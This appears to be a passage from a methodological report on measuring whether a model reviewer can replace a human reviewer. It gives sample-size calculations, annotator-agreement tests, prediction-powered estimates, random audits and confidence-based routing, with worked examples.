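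The researchers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. They also disclose, as a possible bias, that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. When they repeated the experiment on changing data with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same way, though it did find and use real data of the right kind.

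The experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have responded better to human criticism, because no human criticized the substance of their work before they finished. The agents also had to hand in a paper regardless of the reviews. A person supervising the runs could have read the same reviews and told the agents to start again while they still had time and money.

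## How to test whether a model can take over a review step

No published figure can settle whether a model could replace the reviewer in a particular pipeline, because detection rates vary too much with the task, the writing model and the information shown to the reviewer. A team has to measure this on its own work. It should first decide how large a drop in detection it would accept, because a small test will usually find "no significant difference" even when a real difference exists. With 100 errors for each reviewer, a drop from 60% to 55% would be statistically significant at the 5% level only about one time in nine.

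### Recording what the present reviewer does

The easiest way to start is to have the current reviewer keep a log of her work. For each error she finds, she notes its type, its severity and whether she recognised it from the output itself, from a document or from something she happened to know. The team can use these notes on how she recognised errors to work out what a model reviewer would need to see.

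In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked parts of two collections of English sentences translated into logical formulas, and their records are a good template for a review log. For each item, they stored the old formula, the new one, whether the old one was wrong or just unconventional, whether the sentence was ambiguous, and a short explanation of any change. In FOLIO, 10.5% of the items had syntax errors, such as unmatched parentheses, and 32% had well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning. A program can catch many syntax errors, so a team with a similar log would test a model reviewer mainly on errors of meaning.

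The log should also list each rule the reviewer writes, the comment that prompted it, and the number of later outputs in which the mistake could have happened. For example, if six of 60 changes that added an internal connection lacked an allowlist entry before the rule, and one of 70 did afterwards, the rule probably helped. The evidence is still weak, because people tend to write rules just after a run of mistakes, and such runs often end on their own.

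The log takes a minute or two per comment to keep, but it leaves out the errors the reviewer missed. A second person can help estimate how many there are by reading the same outputs separately. Say the reviewer finds 60 errors and a colleague finds 50, of which 30 are the same. The colleague found half of the 60 errors the reviewer found, so if he finds half of all errors, there are about 100, and her detection rate is about 60%. If some errors are hard for both of them to find, the true total is higher and both detection rates are lower than these estimates.

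### Seeded errors and real ones

A seeded-error test gives both reviewers outputs in which the team has planted known errors. The team can then count how many each reviewer missed, which is hard to learn any other way. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the writing model's own errors, especially for a reviewing model that shares the writing model's blind spots. In the earlier example, the same reviewer found 83% of another system's errors and 55% of the writing model's.

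The test therefore also needs real errors from the model that writes the work, as they were before anyone corrected them. Errors taken from the current reviewer's own comments would give her a score of 100%, and errors she let into production would give her 0%, so neither set allows a fair comparison. A fairer source is a random sample of recent outputs that two or three other people have checked with plenty of time. This takes many hours, so a team might do it for a few hundred outputs, use seeded errors for the rest of the test, and report the two results separately.

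Both reviewers should see the normal proportion of correct outputs, since a person who knows that half the items are faulty will look harder than usual. Correct outputs are also needed to count false alarms.

The number of errors or outputs needed for each reviewer is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates to be told apart. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

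| Difference to detect | Needed per reviewer |
|---|---|
| 60% or 40% of errors found | 95 errors |
| 60% or 50% of errors found | 385 errors |
| 60% or 55% of errors found | 1,530 errors |
| 4.0% or 4.5% of live outputs with an escaped error | 25,500 outputs |

The last two rows describe the same pair of reviewers. If 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors, finding 60% of them leaves 40 and finding 55% leaves 45. Comparing the reviewers on live work takes far more material because most outputs contain no errors. A pipeline that produces 1,000 outputs a week would need about a year, and someone would have to examine all 51,000 outputs closely to count the missed errors. A live trial with random assignment is still worth running to catch a large loss or a problem nobody thought to seed, but it can't establish a half-point difference.

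Both reviewers can read the same errors. If their misses are independent, the test needs 1,530 errors in total, instead of the 3,060 needed when each reads a different set. It needs fewer still if they mostly find the same errors. For example, about 460 are enough if both find 50% of the errors, the person alone finds another 10%, and the model alone finds another 5%. The paired results also show which errors only the person finds, and the reason may be in the log.

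Someone also has to decide whether a complaint points at the planted error. Kumar and colleagues gave part of this job to a small language model in their experiments on what reviewers can see, and no person audited any of the scoring. A team that uses a model this way should check a sample of its decisions by hand, including complaints it rejected.

### Comparing the model with several people

When there is no agreed list of errors, a team can test whether the model's verdicts fit in with those of several people. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced, needs at least three people who judge the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen outputs. It works as follows:

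1. Set aside one person's verdicts, say Ann's.
2. For each output, measure how well Ann's verdict agrees with the other people's, and how well the model's does.
3. Calculate the share of outputs on which the model does at least as well as Ann, and the share on which Ann does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's share is significantly higher than Ann's share minus a margin. The margin reflects the lower cost of the model.
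5. Repeat this for each of the other people, and correct for the number of tests.
6. If the model wins against at least half of the people, it passes.

Suppose that on 100 outputs, Ann agrees with her colleagues better than the model does 20 times, the model does better 15 times, and they tie 65 times. Counting ties for both, Ann's share is 85% and the model's is 80%. With the margin of 0.2 that Calderon et al. use for experts, the model wins (p < 0.01). With the 0.1 they use for crowd workers, it doesn't (p ≈ 0.2). The margin is larger for experts because they cost more, but a team that has been paying for expertise may be less willing to accept a loss in quality.

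Calderon and colleagues tested six models, all now old, on ten datasets. At least one model passed the test on nine of the datasets with at least one prompting method. On images of skin lesions, the models passed when judging colour but struggled with shape, so it makes sense to run the test separately for each kind of error.

When errors are rare, the basic version of the test can pass a model that approves everything. Suppose Ann and two colleagues each independently find 60% of the errors in the running example and flag 2% of the correct outputs. In 100 outputs, Ann would agree with her colleagues better than the model would on about two, the errors that all three people flagged. The model would agree with them better on about three, the outputs that only Ann flagged, so it would pass. Calderon and colleagues offer an adjustment for unbalanced labels, and a team looking for rare errors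 shouldn't run the test without one.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the test, which the model that approves everything would fail. The test repeatedly draws three human verdicts per output, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement before and after the replacement. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. The model passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by no more than 10% in at least 95% of the draws. In the example, alpha is about 0.41 for the three people, so it could fall to about 0.35 for a mixed panel. With the model that approves everything, it falls to 0.18.

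This version also works when different people judge different outputs, as in most software teams, though each output still needs three human verdicts. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 outputs are often enough. They ran 201 combinations of 18 models and 20 datasets, and 71 passed. When they used the best of five prompting methods for each combination, 95 passed, but trying five methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. They recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, since below that the reviewers share little judgment for the model to match.

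Both tests measure agreement with people, so a model's score drops if it finds a fault that they all missed. Agreement between two models is even weaker evidence because they may share errors, and a team can measure it by accident. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of the 54 test items and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39, so the agreement figures mostly measure agreement with a model, as the paper acknowledges.

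### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

A team may want to know the defect rate across thousands of outputs when people have time to check only some of them. Using the model's verdicts alone can give a precise but wrong answer. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), confidence intervals based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels to measure the model's bias and then removes it. In its simplest form,

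estimated defect rate = model's flag rate on unchecked outputs + (human defect rate − model's flag rate) on checked outputs

Suppose people carefully check 1,000 random outputs and find 100 defective. The model reviewer flags 73 of the same outputs, 55 correctly and 18 wrongly. On another 10,000 outputs that nobody has checked, it flags 6.9%. The estimated defect rate is 6.9% + (10.0% − 7.3%), or 9.6%. The 95% margin of error is about 1.6 points, compared with 1.9 for the 1,000 human checks alone. Without the model, people would have had to check about 1,310 outputs to be as precise. Weighting the model's verdicts by about 0.64, the best value here, raises that number to about 1,510.

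That is a useful saving but far from a replacement. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that it can't be much larger in an important case. The most that an unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels by is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the true verdicts and the model's. If the judge is right no more often than the model it judges, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. Having it label a million more outputs doesn't help, because the remaining uncertainty is about its bias, and only human labels can reduce that.

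In the running example, the reviewer gives the wrong verdict on 63 of 1,000 outputs and the writer gets 100 wrong. The reviewer is slightly better than the writer, so a looser limit of about 3.2 applies. The actual value of 1 / (1 − ρ²) is only 1.6, so even a reviewer better than the writer may save less than half the labels.

The limit applies to labels from randomly chosen outputs. Dorner and colleagues say larger savings are possible when checking is substantially easier than doing the task. In their experiments, the factor exceeded two mainly when strong models judged much weaker ones. Those models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a team uses. They also show that high agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. In the running example, a reviewer that flagged 1% of outputs at random would match the true labels about 89% of the time and save nothing.

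A team comparing two pipelines, for instance with different writing models, can use a similar calculation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the difference in human scores and the difference in automatic scores. A correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of the labels. In the paper's machine translation tests, giving both systems the same inputs was generally more efficient.

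Most of these methods assume that the choice of outputs for human checking doesn't depend on earlier results, so a team can't simply reuse outputs that somebody found suspicious. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out this limitation. The intervals can also be too narrow when there are few labels. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), when people had labelled 5% of the items, 95% intervals contained the true value between 89% and 95% of the time. A correction measured for one judge may also not suit its successor. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a strong preference for long answers in cheap judges but none in frontier ones.

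### Auditing accepted work at random

After a model takes over, people should keep reading a random sample of what it accepts. If they read 300 outputs and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. This follows from asking how high the rate p could be while still leaving a 5% chance of 300 clean outputs:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

The bound assumes that the auditor notices every error. If she finds only 60% of them, a clean audit of 300 outputs shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. Auditors therefore need more time than ordinary reviewers, and ideally shouldn't know that a model has already approved the output. At ten minutes each, 300 readings take 50 hours. They could be spread over six weeks at 50 a week, which would also reveal a gradual decline in quality.

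An audit of 300 outputs works well for common errors. In the running example, where 4.5% of outputs have an escaped error, the 300 would contain 13 or 14, and the auditor would find about eight. She can then write rules about the errors she found, an opportunity the team loses if it only counts failures. To check for an error that would be unacceptable even once in 10,000 outputs, she would need to read about 30,000 outputs without finding one. The team should instead try to prevent such an error with a strict automatic check, or have a person approve every change that could cause it.

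### Sending selected work to people

If people can read only part of the work, it seems sensible to give them the part where the model's confidence is lowest. Brunello and colleagues measured how well this can work. Two reviewers had found that about 42% of the formulas in the study's samples from FOLIO and MALLS were wrong. The researchers then had Google's Gemma 4 label each formula correct, incorrect or uncertain, and propose a replacement for any it didn't label correct. A simulated person read the uncertain formulas first, then those labeled incorrect, then the rest.

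| Share of items a person must read to reach 90% accuracy | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas, random order | 76% | 76% |
| Formulas newly written by the model, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Gemma's verdicts and corrections, doubtful items first | 20% | 5% |

The order of reading explains only part of this. A person who reads five of the 100 MALLS items can correct at most five, so at least 85 must have been right before the person began, compared with 58 originally. Most of the improvement therefore came from Gemma's own corrections. The simulated person also fixed every error she saw, which a real reviewer wouldn't.

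Gemma called about half of the items correct, and over 97% of those were, so its verdicts were very informative in data with many errors. Brunello and colleagues also tried a third collection that was already correct, where the process spoiled no more than 5% of the items. Spoiling that many would be a substantial drawback in a pipeline with a 10% error rate. The researchers advise using a small labelled sample to check that the model rarely rejects correct work before relying on it elsewhere. Prompts that told the models to be sceptical made the ordering worse, so the prompt is worth testing too.

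Routing by confidence fails when the writer and the reviewer share errors, because a shared error looks normal to the reviewer. In the running example, the model approves 927 outputs, of which 45 are defective, and 40 of those defects are shared errors. Suppose a person reads the fifth of the approvals in which the model is least confident. If the model is as confident in the shared errors as in correct work, she will see about eight of the 40, no more than in a random fifth. Even if she also sees all five other defects, and catches 60% of the defects she sees, about 37 of the 45 will escape. If the model is more confident in the shared errors than in difficult but correct outputs, she would do better to read a random fifth.

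A team can combine the two approaches by giving every output some chance of human review. People might read half of the outputs the model is unsure about and one in 20 of the rest. Each error they find in the second group counts as 20 in the estimated total. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) uses a similar method, and its estimates remain unbiased even if the model's confidence is misleading. Many shared errors will still go uncorrected, but the team will eventually learn that they exist.

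Routing can also depend on the type of verdict. In *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a model judged whether evidence supported claims in encyclopedia articles written by other models. It labelled only 1.2% of the claims in one large set as refuted, so a random audit of 99 verdicts would have included about one refuted claim. The researchers instead gave a human annotator 33 verdicts of each type: supported, refuted and insufficient evidence. They did the same with ten of each type for claims checked against other websites.

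The annotator agreed with 88% to 94% of the "supported" and "insufficient" verdicts but counted only 24 refuted claims among the first 99, so at least nine of the 33 "refuted" verdicts were wrong. An overall agreement rate would have hidden this difference. The samples are small, though. If 29 of 33 verdicts are right, the true rate could be from about 72% to 97%. There was also only one annotator, who saw the model's verdict before answering.

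Saeed and Razniewski say that the disagreements largely cancel out, but that is for a sample with equal numbers of each verdict. In the full set, 68.4% of the claims were labelled "supported". If a tenth of those labels were wrong, about 7% of all claims would be mislabelled, while errors in a quarter of the "refuted" labels would affect only 0.3%. A team that audits equal numbers of approvals and rejections likewise has to weight the results by how often the reviewer gives each verdict.

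### Testing who writes the rules

None of these tests measures the effect of rules the reviewer hasn't written yet, so the team also needs an experiment that runs for several cycles. It starts with three copies of the pipeline that have the same writing model, rules and kind of tasks. After each batch, a person adds rules to one copy, a model adds rules to another, and nobody adds any to the third. Each copy then attempts new tasks that neither rule-writer has seen. Other people, who don't know which copy produced an output, count the defects before any review. After four or five cycles, the differences in defect counts show the effect of the added rules.

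Large effects can be detected with far fewer outputs than small ones. If one set of rules halves the defect rate from 10% to 5%, the team needs about 430 outputs per copy to detect the difference, but telling 10% from 9% takes about 13,500 per copy. Testing one person's rules measures only how good that person's rules are, so the team needs to include several people and several separate runs of the model, even if this means fewer outputs for each.

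The person and the model should write their rules from the same list of errors. Otherwise the person may win because she noticed more errors, not because she wrote better rules. In SkillsBench, agents had no such list because they wrote their skills before anyone had attempted the task. To measure both abilities, the team can test all four combinations of which one finds the errors and which one writes the rules. It should also record false alarms and the cost of each task. Since a long rule file can do harm, the team should also try removing old rules one at a time.

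Five cycles are too few to test a rule about something that happens once a year. The team can test such a rule on old incidents by giving the model the reports that people had at the time and checking whether its rules would have prevented later failures. This takes little effort, but the model's training data may include the outcome if the code or the incident report is public.

People also have to leave the model's copy alone, or its results will include their corrections.
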